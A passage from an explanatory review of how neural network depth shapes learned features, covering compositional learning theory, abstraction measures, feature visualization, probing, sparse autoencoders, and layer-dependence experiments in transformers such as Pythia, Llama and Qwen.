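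The result requires a favourable random start, and the probability of getting one does not shrink as d grows. It also requires the true weights to be spread over many inputs and the nonlinear function's output to correlate with its input. With K = 4, gradient descent needs about d³ examples, while a method based on matrix decompositions needs only about d².

### A hierarchy the first layer cannot see

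All of these results assume, in one form or another, that lower-level features correlate with the label. Neural Low-Degree Filtering, the simplified model by Dandi and colleagues, makes this requirement easy to see. Let z be the current representation of an input, at first the input itself, and let y be its label, shifted so that the labels average zero. Each layer then takes three steps:

1. Compute the table C = average over the training examples of y·z·zᵀ.
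2. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or flips without turning. Keep those with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring the sign, and project z onto them.
3. Multiply the result by random weights and apply a nonlinear function. This gives the next z.

After the last layer, a linear function of z predicts the label. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the average of y·(v·z)², so the procedure selects directions whose squared activation correlates with the label. The full version also keeps the direction given by the average of y·z, the linear correlation. Dandi and colleagues derive the method as an approximation to early gradient descent when the starting weights are very small, and even smaller in later layers.

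Take two inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x₁x₂. This is XOR in another notation, since y is −1 exactly when the inputs differ. The linear correlation is zero, because the average of y·x₁ is the average of x₂. The diagonal entries of C are zero as well, since x₁² = 1 and y averages zero. But the off-diagonal entry is the average of x₁x₂·x₁x₂, which is 1:

C = [0 1; 1 0], where the semicolon separates the rows.

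Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the new features are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Squaring gives

(x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂ and (x₁ − x₂)² = 2 − 2x₁x₂.

The label is now a linear function of the features, equal to a quarter of the first square minus a quarter of the second. The method uses random nonlinear units instead of exact squares, but enough of them can approximate squaring. Unlike in the earlier XOR network, the useful directions come from the data.

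Now let y = x₁x₂x₃x₄. This target is just as compositional, since it is the product of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and a small deep network with the right weights computes it. But every entry of C is zero. For example, the entry for x₁ and x₂ is the average of x₁x₂x₃x₄·x₁x₂, which reduces to the average of x₃x₄, which is zero. C therefore gives the first layer no signal favoring x₁x₂ over anything else, so the second layer has no useful features to build on.

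Adding the intermediate products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ to the target restores the signal. The target is then y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The entries of C for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) are now 1, and the first layer finds both pairs. If a = x₁x₂ and b = x₃x₄, then y = a + b + ab, and the second layer can find ab the same way the first found x₁x₂.

With only four inputs, a network could memorise all 16 cases. Partial signals matter when the relevant inputs are hidden among many others. Among 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs but 3,921,225 groups of four, and a learner without partial signals would have to find the right group all at once.

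Dandi and colleagues call the helpful property low-degree compositionality. It explains why adding layers can help a lot on one task and hardly at all on another, even if a deep network could represent both equally well. But the method uses only squared activations, so C = 0 does not prove that every form of gradient descent fails. Higher-order correlations exist, but they are weaker at the start of training and harder to extract.

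They also worked out how many training examples a visible hierarchy can save. In an artificial two-level task with d inputs and about √d intermediate features, their method needed on the order of d^2.5 examples, whereas a method with fixed features needed at least d^4 to do better than guessing. For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 examples versus 100 million. They argue that recursive feature machines probably also need at least d^4 examples, because they have to fit a useful predictor before they can compute which inputs matter.

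The evidence from real images is more modest. Dandi and colleagues trained several methods to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Their method made fewer errors than linear regression or a three-layer network with fixed random features. It matched or beat gradient descent when data was scarce or the networks were early in training, but gradient descent overtook it with more data and more steps. Keeping more directions did not always help, because the weak ones were mostly noise when examples were scarce.

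The convolutional version produced colour and edge detectors in its first layer without backpropagation, and its deeper features responded to more specific patterns. In the fully connected version, individual directions became reliable at about the training-set sizes the theory had predicted. When gradient descent trained the layers one at a time, each layer's features in turn moved towards those the method produced, but this clear sequence disappeared when all layers were trained together, as in ordinary training.

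### Does depth make features more abstract?

Testing claim (c), that representations grow more abstract with depth, requires a way to measure abstraction. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses a measure also found in neuroscience. Suppose the inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives one difference vector, and the blue shapes give another in the same way. The abstraction score α of the concept "shape" is the cosine similarity of these two vectors. A score of 1 means that changing a circle into a square moves the representation in the same direction whatever the colour. A probe (a small model that predicts a property from the activations) trained to recognise shape on red objects will then also tend to work on blue ones.

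For a deep linear network with L hidden layers, they calculated the score of the last hidden layer at the end of training:

arctanh α_final = (1/(L + 1))·arctanh α_inputs + (L/(L + 1))·arctanh α_targets.

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1. Apart from that, the final score is a weighted average of how abstract the inputs and the targets already are, and depth shifts the weight towards the targets. Two opposite cases show the effect:

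| Hidden layers L | Inputs 0.2, targets 0.8 | Inputs 0.8, targets 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

In this model, adding layers makes the final representation more abstract only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Otherwise, it makes the representation less abstract. Within a trained network, the abstraction score also changes steadily with each layer, from its value for the inputs to its value for the last hidden layer.

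This fits the suspicion that growing abstraction is partly a property of classifiers. If shape and colour have separate labels, the targets are perfectly abstract, and the formula gives a final score of 1 even with a single hidden layer. In next-word prediction, the targets are less neatly separated, so the outcome depends more on the inputs.

The formula assumes that the output layer is always optimal for the current features, that shape and colour vary independently in a particular symmetric way, and that all layers strengthen each feature equally. Yang and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on pictures of coloured shapes, which violate most of these assumptions. The score still rose from layer to layer and was higher in deeper networks.

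The nonlinear steps that make depth useful can also make a concept's direction depend more on its context. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that relu and several similar functions never raise a positive abstraction score and generally lower it. With relu, even perfectly abstract targets no longer guarantee a score of 1. They saw the same effect in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google. They removed the nonlinear function from the small network just before the final residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The scores rose for all 18 translation pairs they tested, such as English to Spanish, and probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average.

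## What have researchers found inside the layers?

Much of the evidence that features grow more abstract with depth comes from pictures of what the units in image networks respond to. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as small images. Units in later layers take other units' activations as input, so researchers need a way to translate their activations back into pixels.

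### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed such a method. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Each filter in such a network produces a feature map, a grid of activations with one value for each position in the picture. After some layers, a step called max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. To find out what had caused a particular activation, Zeiler and Fergus worked backwards:

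1. Keep the chosen activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum was. This requires a record of the positions from the forward pass.
3. Apply relu to remove negative values.
4. Apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which gives values for the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 down to the pixels.

For a random selection of feature maps, the researchers traced the nine strongest activations across a set of new photographs back to pictures of what had caused them. Maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and maps in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 for whole objects, such as keyboards, or dogs in various poses. The photographs that most strongly activated one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the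 traced-back pictures showed that it responded to grass in the background rather than to a whole object.

Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by moving a grey square across photographs. A map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in its traced-back picture. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the network classify the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active layer-5 map responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended more on the wheel. So the most active feature in a layer is not always the one that affects the output most.

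*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out that such methods have a general weakness, because the people who make the pictures usually also decide by eye what they show. The progression from small patterns to large ones also comes partly from the network's design. A first-layer unit in this network receives a patch of 7 by 7 pixels from a picture of 224 by 224. Training could not make it detect a dog's face, because a recognisable face does not fit in the patch. Each later layer combines neighbouring patches and so covers more of the picture. Training determines which patterns of each size the units respond to.

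A later method creates a picture from scratch. It starts with random noise, uses backpropagation to compute how each pixel affects a chosen unit, and changes the pixels instead of the weights:

new pixel = old pixel + step size × slope of the unit's activation.

Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that the results for GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, progress from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The full article in the journal Distill, *Feature Visualization* (2017), explains that this procedure mostly produces meaningless fine-grained noise unless researchers add constraints, such as blurring or slightly shifting the picture at each step. The resulting picture therefore depends on the constraints as well as the unit.

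A single picture can also mislead. For one GoogLeNet unit, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures and required them to differ, some had no eyes and showed only the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

### How one network detects cars

A picture of what activates a unit doesn't show how the network computes that activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore studied the weights between units, again in GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1. In a convolutional layer, the weights from an earlier feature map to a later unit form a small grid, such as 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position.

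One unit in the later half of the network responds to cars. It takes input from a window detector and a wheel detector in the previous layer, and its weights favour windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom. No one designed this arrangement, which roughly matches the layout of a car. A third input comes from a detector for car bodies, according to *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of the essay.

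This supports claim (b), that later features are combinations of earlier ones, more directly than a series of pictures can. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that people often infer (b) from a deep network's formula alone, although the formula would hold even if no layer's activations corresponded to anything a person could name. Duede's example is a network that predicts the energy change when a material forms. Its developers looked at the activations in its early and late layers and concluded that it had learned chemistry.

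The car detector partly answers Duede, because Olah and colleagues first identified what the units respond to and then found weights arranged like the parts of a car. For units that detect curves, they also set all the weights by hand according to their own explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the learned ones. But these cases cover a small part of one network, and even the curve detectors have many small incoming weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand.

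### Boundaries and depth in a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, attention can connect any two parts of a picture from the first layer on, so the design does not force small patterns to come first. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) examined one such network, ViT-B/16, trained only to classify photographs. The network cuts each picture into 196 patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers at every layer. Sanghavi trained linear probes to predict from these numbers whether a patch contains the boundary of an object and how far away its visible surface is.

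A linear probe measures how easily a later step could read a property. In the XOR network, for example, a probe for the XOR output would fail when applied to the two inputs but succeed on the hidden layer.

| Layer | Boundaries: average precision (higher is better) | Depth: average error in metres (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first block) | 0.456 | 1.127 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.076 |
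| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 |
| 12 (last) | 0.617 | 0.992 |

With random weights in place of the trained ones, the scores stayed near 0.60 and 1.1 metres at most layers, so training produced most of the improvement.

Sanghavi names layer 5 as best for boundaries and layer 8 as best for depth, and concludes that local structure comes before the layout of the scene. The best layers are weak evidence for this order, since the average depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8. The early layers are stronger evidence, because by layer 3 the boundary score has made 96% of its total improvement and the depth error only 20%.

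An object's outline and distance are both harder to read at the last layer, where the boundary score is barely above the random network's (0.593). This layer is still the best place to look for the object's class. Sanghavi's explanation is that the last layers specialise in telling classes apart and discard spatial detail that does not help. A lower probe score could also mean that the detail is still there in a form a linear function cannot read.

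### Language models and their middle layers

BERT was the first language model that researchers probed in great detail. It is a transformer from Google that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) summarises early results showing that BERT's lower layers encode surface information, such as word position, and its higher layers encode more of the meaning. This resembles the sequence in image networks.

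Later studies give a less orderly picture. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on what transformers learn about syntax. Most of the 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to read point to the middle layers, though usually as where the signal is strongest, not the only place it occurs. More than half of the results in the review come from BERT and its variants, so they may not apply to the models behind current chatbots.

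Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, took representations from every layer of several language models and tested them on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic or grouping similar ones. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer favours the intermediate layers, but the average score over all tasks also peaked before the last layer.

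They also measured how much each layer compresses a text. Take the representations of all its words and work out what share p of their total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of the table of dot products). The entropy is then

S = −(sum over the directions of p × log p).

The entropy S is zero if all the words have the same representation, and log r if their representations spread evenly over r directions. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word, entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and more so in larger models. In BERT, it stayed high in all layers.

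Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. To test this, they compared five vision transformers. In the four trained without autoregression, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose through to the last layers. In the fifth, AIM, which predicts the next patch of a picture, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in language models. This suggests that their explanation may be right, but the evidence comes from only one autoregressive image model. The rise in the other four does not conflict with Sanghavi's results, because Skean and colleagues probed for the class of an object, not for boundaries or depth.

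The useful middle layers do not simply replace syntax with meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. Their similarity score is 0 when two sets of representations are unrelated and 1 when every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both.

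For sentences with the same syntax, the score was above 0.7 at every layer when the representations kept the order of the words. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. To find a direction for each sentence's meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the representations of its translations into six languages. Removing that direction made paraphrases much less similar but hardly affected the syntax score. But removing the direction for syntax did affect the scores for meaning.

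The "middle" layers where meaning is clearest can sit at quite different depths in different models. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study in which the meaning of individual words was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that syntax was easiest to read in the earliest layers of two models that process computer code. Information about what a program does, regardless of its programming language, was clearest in layers 8 to 15 of one model and 31 to 43 of the other.

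A layer also does not need to be large for its representations to be useful. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained language models whose layers had different widths. Models that were narrow in the middle and wide at both ends worked best, with a lower loss than constant-width models with the same number of weights. The researchers had first expected wide middle layers to work best, because earlier studies had located the processing of meaning there.

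### Information a model has but does not use

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a hidden unit is active exactly when the input sentence is a question, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe would identify questions from that unit without error, yet deleting the unit would not change the network's output.

Real models can also encode information that their answers don't reflect. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, although Mary is the nearer name. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, chose the right paraphrase for 95.8% of the "told" sentences but only 58.3% of the "promised" ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its answers fit a preference for the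 nearest name. Yet a linear probe on its activations identified the right person in every "promised" sentence. The gap between the probe and the model is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the probe's score is the best over all layers and several combinations of words, and only 24 of the sentences were "promised" sentences.

Showing that a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. Sanghavi removed the direction that the depth probe reads. At layer 8 this raised the probe's error from 0.875 to 1.601 metres, while removing random directions made almost no difference. But the test did not measure the effect on the network's classifications, so, as Sanghavi acknowledges, it does not show that the network uses depth to recognise objects.

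In a more complete test, described in a review by Graichen and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà made the language model Gemma 2B switch between singular and plural verbs by changing selected activations while it processed Spanish sentences. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervened in this way. Many more found syntax with probes, but the probes succeeded about equally often on constructions that models handle well and on ones they handle badly. A probe's success is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do.

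### Features that share units

GoogLeNet does not give every feature its own unit. Olah and colleagues describe one unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no visible property in common. They also found that the layer after the car detector spreads the car feature over several units, many of which mainly detect dogs, instead of devoting one to cars. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units.

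Two units are enough to show how this works. Let three features, A, B and C, correspond to three directions at angles of 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a later step multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds the products and applies relu.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
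|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units store three features without error as long as only one feature is present at a time. If two occur together, each appears at half its strength, and if all three occur together, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs. Unit 1 responds to all three features, so someone who studied it alone would find no single meaning.

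Larger layers have room for far more features. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In the 768-dimensional space of Sanghavi's transformer, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the example, so features would interfere much less.

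If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that they train on the activations h of a finished model. It has many more hidden units than h has numbers, and it tries to rebuild h from as few of them as possible:

c = relu(Eh + b)

rebuilt h = Dc + d

loss = squared difference between h and rebuilt h + λ × (sum of the entries of c).

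Each column of the table D is a direction of length 1, and each entry of c is the strength of that direction in h. The last term penalises using many directions at once. In the example above, describing feature B with its own direction adds a penalty of λ, while using the axes of the two units adds (0.5 + 0.87)λ, or 1.37λ, so training favours the true direction. Researchers then name each entry of c by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it most.

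The penalty in the loss has a known weakness: it makes features look weaker than they are. For a single direction of strength 1, the loss is (1 − c)² + λc, where c is the estimated strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is smallest at c = 1 − λ/2, which is below the true strength. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries instead of adding a penalty.

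A more serious problem arises when one feature implies another. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and every dog activates both. With one hidden unit for each direction, the penalty for a dog is 2λ. If the dog unit instead points along the sum of the two directions, that unit alone can represent a dog, with a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The penalty for other animals stays the same. Training therefore favors a unit that seems to mean "animal" but doesn't activate for dogs, so anyone using it to detect animals would miss every dog. This fault is known as feature absorption.

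Researchers choose the number of hidden units, and a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so the method does not establish how many features a layer has. Some hidden units stop responding to any input, and ReLU then passes no error back to them, so they stop learning. The rebuilt activations also differ from the originals, and the missing part may affect the model's output. As with probes, finding a direction does not show that the model uses it. Researchers still have to change the activation along that direction and check whether the output changes in the way they would expect from the label.

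## Do the layers of a language model build on one another?

In GoogLeNet, the weights into the car detector show directly that a later feature combines earlier ones. Claim (b) is harder to test in a transformer, because a transformer layer does not replace its input. It adds an update to the residual stream, and the model keeps one such stream for each token (a word or part of a word). If h is the state of the stream when it reaches layer l, and gₗ(h) is the update the layer computes from it, the next layer receives

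h + gₗ(h).

After 80 layers, the stream contains the original input plus 80 updates. Any layer can therefore read the input and everything earlier layers have written, though only as a single sum in which features overlap. The formula does not specify how the layers use this sum. The model would amount to 80 shallow computations added together if every layer used only the original input, and to one 80-step computation if every layer needed the previous layer's update. Claim (b) holds for a language model only to the extent that its layers depend on earlier layers' updates.

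### Removing and reordering layers

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image networks in which each layer adds its output to its input. With two such layers, data can take four routes: through both, through either one, or through neither. With n layers there are 2ⁿ routes, and removing a layer closes half of them. A network without these additions has only one route, and removing any layer breaks it.

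Veit and colleagues trained a network with 54 removable blocks on CIFAR-10. Removing almost any single block made no noticeable difference, whereas removing any layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing ten blocks left only one in 1,024 of the routes through the network, yet the error was only around 20%. The error also rose gradually as they swapped more blocks. They concluded that the network behaved like an ensemble, a collection of shallower networks whose answers are averaged.

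Transformers behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the deletion test and reports that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several language models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining.

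Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the middle layers of Llama 2 and BERT. They ran these layers in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel on the same input with the outputs averaged. Performance declined gradually in each case, and both reordered versions did better than leaving the layers out. So a middle layer can still contribute when its input comes from a layer that doesn't normally precede it. But the layers are not interchangeable, because replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one gave worse results than removing them.

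Tasks differ in how much they depend on the order of the layers. Sun and colleagues saw the steepest declines on science questions and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the smallest on tasks that mainly need word meaning and common sense. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that removing deep layers did not hurt performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but immediately hurt performance on GSM8K. Removing them also hurt performance on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that Sun and colleagues count among the less sensitive tasks, so the division between reasoning and other tasks is not clean.

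### Which layers affect later ones

A model can give the same answer after losing a layer even if much of its internal computation has changed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, therefore measured the internal change. They ran the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models on mathematics problems, then ran them again with one layer s skipped, and compared the updates of every later layer l:

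influence of s on l = size of the change in l's update ÷ size of l's normal update.

They recorded the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that they would catch a dependence between layers even if the model rarely used it. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but changed the model's prediction just as much. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

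In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. If the layers in the second half were computing intermediate results for later use, skipping them should have had a larger effect.

The logit lens gives similar results. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. From about the middle of the model onwards, the logit lens's five most likely tokens increasingly matched those of the model's final prediction.

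Late layers may have weak influence partly because the residual stream grows. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. Suppose every update has length 1 and points in a new direction. After 4 updates the stream has length 2, so leaving one out changes it by half its length. After 64 updates it has length 8, so leaving one out changes it by only an eighth. Influence would then fall with depth even if all the layers worked in the same way. But this effect is gradual, and Csordás and colleagues found a sharp change near the middle. At the same point, the updates switched from mostly cancelling what was already in the stream to mostly strengthening it.

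One of their models, Qwen 3 32B, did not fit the pattern. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. They accumulated information in the stream, and later layers began to combine it around layer 40.

### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, argue against the view that layers make nearly independent corrections. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, they compare the update that j makes after i with the update it would have made if i had been absent:

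δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

Take a stream with a single number, h = 1, to which layer i adds 2, so that layer j receives 3. Three possible rules for layer j give:

| Rule for layer j | Update with layer i (state 3) | Update without layer i (state 1) | δ | Size of δ ÷ actual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always add 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add relu(state − 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Move halfway towards 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

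The layers are independent under the rule "always add 1". Under the relu rule, layer j does something only because layer i acted first, which is what people usually mean by building on an earlier result. The last column shows the score Kim and Lim report. It can exceed 1, so it is not the share of an update that comes from cooperation.

For three layers, they take the result of running all three, subtract the results of the three pairs, add back the results of the three single layers, and subtract the original input. This leaves only the part of the result that requires all three layers together. The same pattern of alternating signs works for larger groups, and a group of six takes 64 partial runs. They measured groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, whose developers have released copies from different stages of training.

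To find out whether the joint part matters, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the group. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens between which a model is choosing. For Pythia-6.9B, which normally has a perplexity of 19.3 on the test text, the results were:

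| Layers in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Score at the last checkpoint | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Perplexity after deleting the joint part | ×6.6 | ×809 | ×63 | ×1,472 | ×1,253 |
| Perplexity after deleting a random vector | ×3.0 | ×2.0 | ×5.4 | ×162 | ×898 |

The score rose during training in all 35 combinations of model and group size, and deleting the joint part always did more damage than the random vector did. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2.1 billion tokens of training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

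The size of the damage is harder to interpret. A random vector is probably a lenient control, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions matter little to later layers. Even so, for groups of six in Pythia-6.9B the two kinds of deletion did similar damage. In Amber-7B, deleting the joint part of four layers raised perplexity by only about 10%, compared with 4% for the random vector. As Kim and Lim acknowledge, the partial runs also put layers into states that never occur in normal use. This could inflate the scores for large groups.

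A more basic limit is that a high score rules out independent corrections, but not repeated corrections of the same kind. If layer i also follows the rule "move halfway towards 5", it still adds 2 to the starting state of 1, and both layers do the same thing, which is to remove half of the remaining error. The later layer depends on the earlier one only because less error is left to remove. The score is still 1, as it is for the relu rule, and it stays at 1 for a group of any size.

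Corrections that each remove the same fraction of the remaining error would not reproduce the Pythia results, though. If every layer removed 35%, the score would be 0.54 for two layers, as in Pythia-6.9B, but 0.05 for six, where Kim and Lim measured 1.40.

### How far the findings conflict

The two studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Csordás and colleagues do not dispute that layers build on one another in the first half of a model, where Kim and Lim mostly found the strongest cooperation in larger groups of layers. Among blocks of four layers, the one with the highest score was near the start in all five Pythia models and in OLMo. In Pythia-6.9B, that block was layers 3 to 6, and removing it raised perplexity from 19.3 to 8,146. Removing layers 22 to 25, the block with the lowest score, raised perplexity only to 39.7.

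For pairs of layers, however, the highest score was near the end in five of the seven models. This fits the observation by Csordás and colleagues that the last few layers of Llama again make large updates, but it does not fit a simple split between a first half whose layers work together and a second half whose layers work independently. Amber-7B is a clearer exception to that split, since its highest-scoring block of four was layers 27 to 30 of 32.

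The results are also hard to compare directly because the measurements differ. Kim and Lim studied models with up to 7 billion weights on encyclopedia text, and considered only neighbouring layers. Csordás and colleagues studied models with up to 405 billion weights on mathematics, and traced effects between distant layers and between tokens. A late layer can respond to its neighbour's update, which Kim and Lim's measure requires for a high score, without producing anything needed to process a later token.

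### Tracing a chain of steps

To see how later layers use what earlier layers compute, researchers have to trace a particular answer through the model, because neither kind of average shows this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for the request for a capital, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this chain.

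Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, located the stages of a simpler case of recall in Pythia-12b. The model should complete a sentence about the Space Needle's downtown location with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name so that the model failed, then restored the original state at one layer and one token at a time. Restoring a layer in either of two separate groups could bring back the correct answer. Liu and colleagues interpret the earlier group as retrieving stored information about the landmark, and the later group as extracting the city from it.

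Csordás and colleagues accept that mechanisms of this kind span several layers, but they say evidence is missing for flexible composition, in which a model sometimes outputs a result directly and at other times feeds it into another high-level step. The Dallas example shows that a model can use an intermediate result, but not that it would answer a five-step question by simply extending the chain.

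### Do harder problems use more layers?

If each step in solving a problem needs the result of the one before, problems with more steps should use deeper layers of the model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. In arithmetic examples, all the numbers in a problem stopped mattering at about the same layer, whereas in a step-by-step calculation the later numbers should have kept mattering into deeper layers.

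*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports similar results for the Qwen 2.5 family. In the 64-layer base model, the switch from cancelling to strengthening came at layer 43 for common-sense questions and at layer 46 for both school and competition mathematics. Models trained to reason at length did not use more of their layers either, and Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better answers to the extra steps they write out. Some of the measures were unstable, however. One put the effective depth of a small reasoning model at layer 1 for school problems and layer 24 for competition problems.

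*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) controlled difficulty more tightly. The models read short family stories and had to name the relation between two people in a single token. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, working out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter takes two steps. Other stories required up to ten steps.

In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to short stories became readable several layers earlier than correct answers to long ones. Most smaller models didn't show this difference, but they also solved few of the stories. Models generally started combining information across tokens at earlier layers when the stories were longer.

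The disagreement may arise partly from whether a study measures a single answer token or averages over the whole answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model recalls a fact several tokens long, the first token needs more depth than the rest. The two studies that found no link to difficulty averaged over the whole answer, which can hide such a difference.

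Training can greatly strengthen the link between a problem's difficulty and the depth at which its answer emerges. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, answers to harder stories emerged later in the network, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they adjusted only the attention weights, the models kept both abilities, but answers emerged at similar depths for stories of all lengths. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more depth for later steps. The architecture therefore allows a model to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary pretraining seems to encourage this only weakly.

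### Spreading one computation over more layers

Among 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for width. To learn what the extra layers do, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear function to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's.

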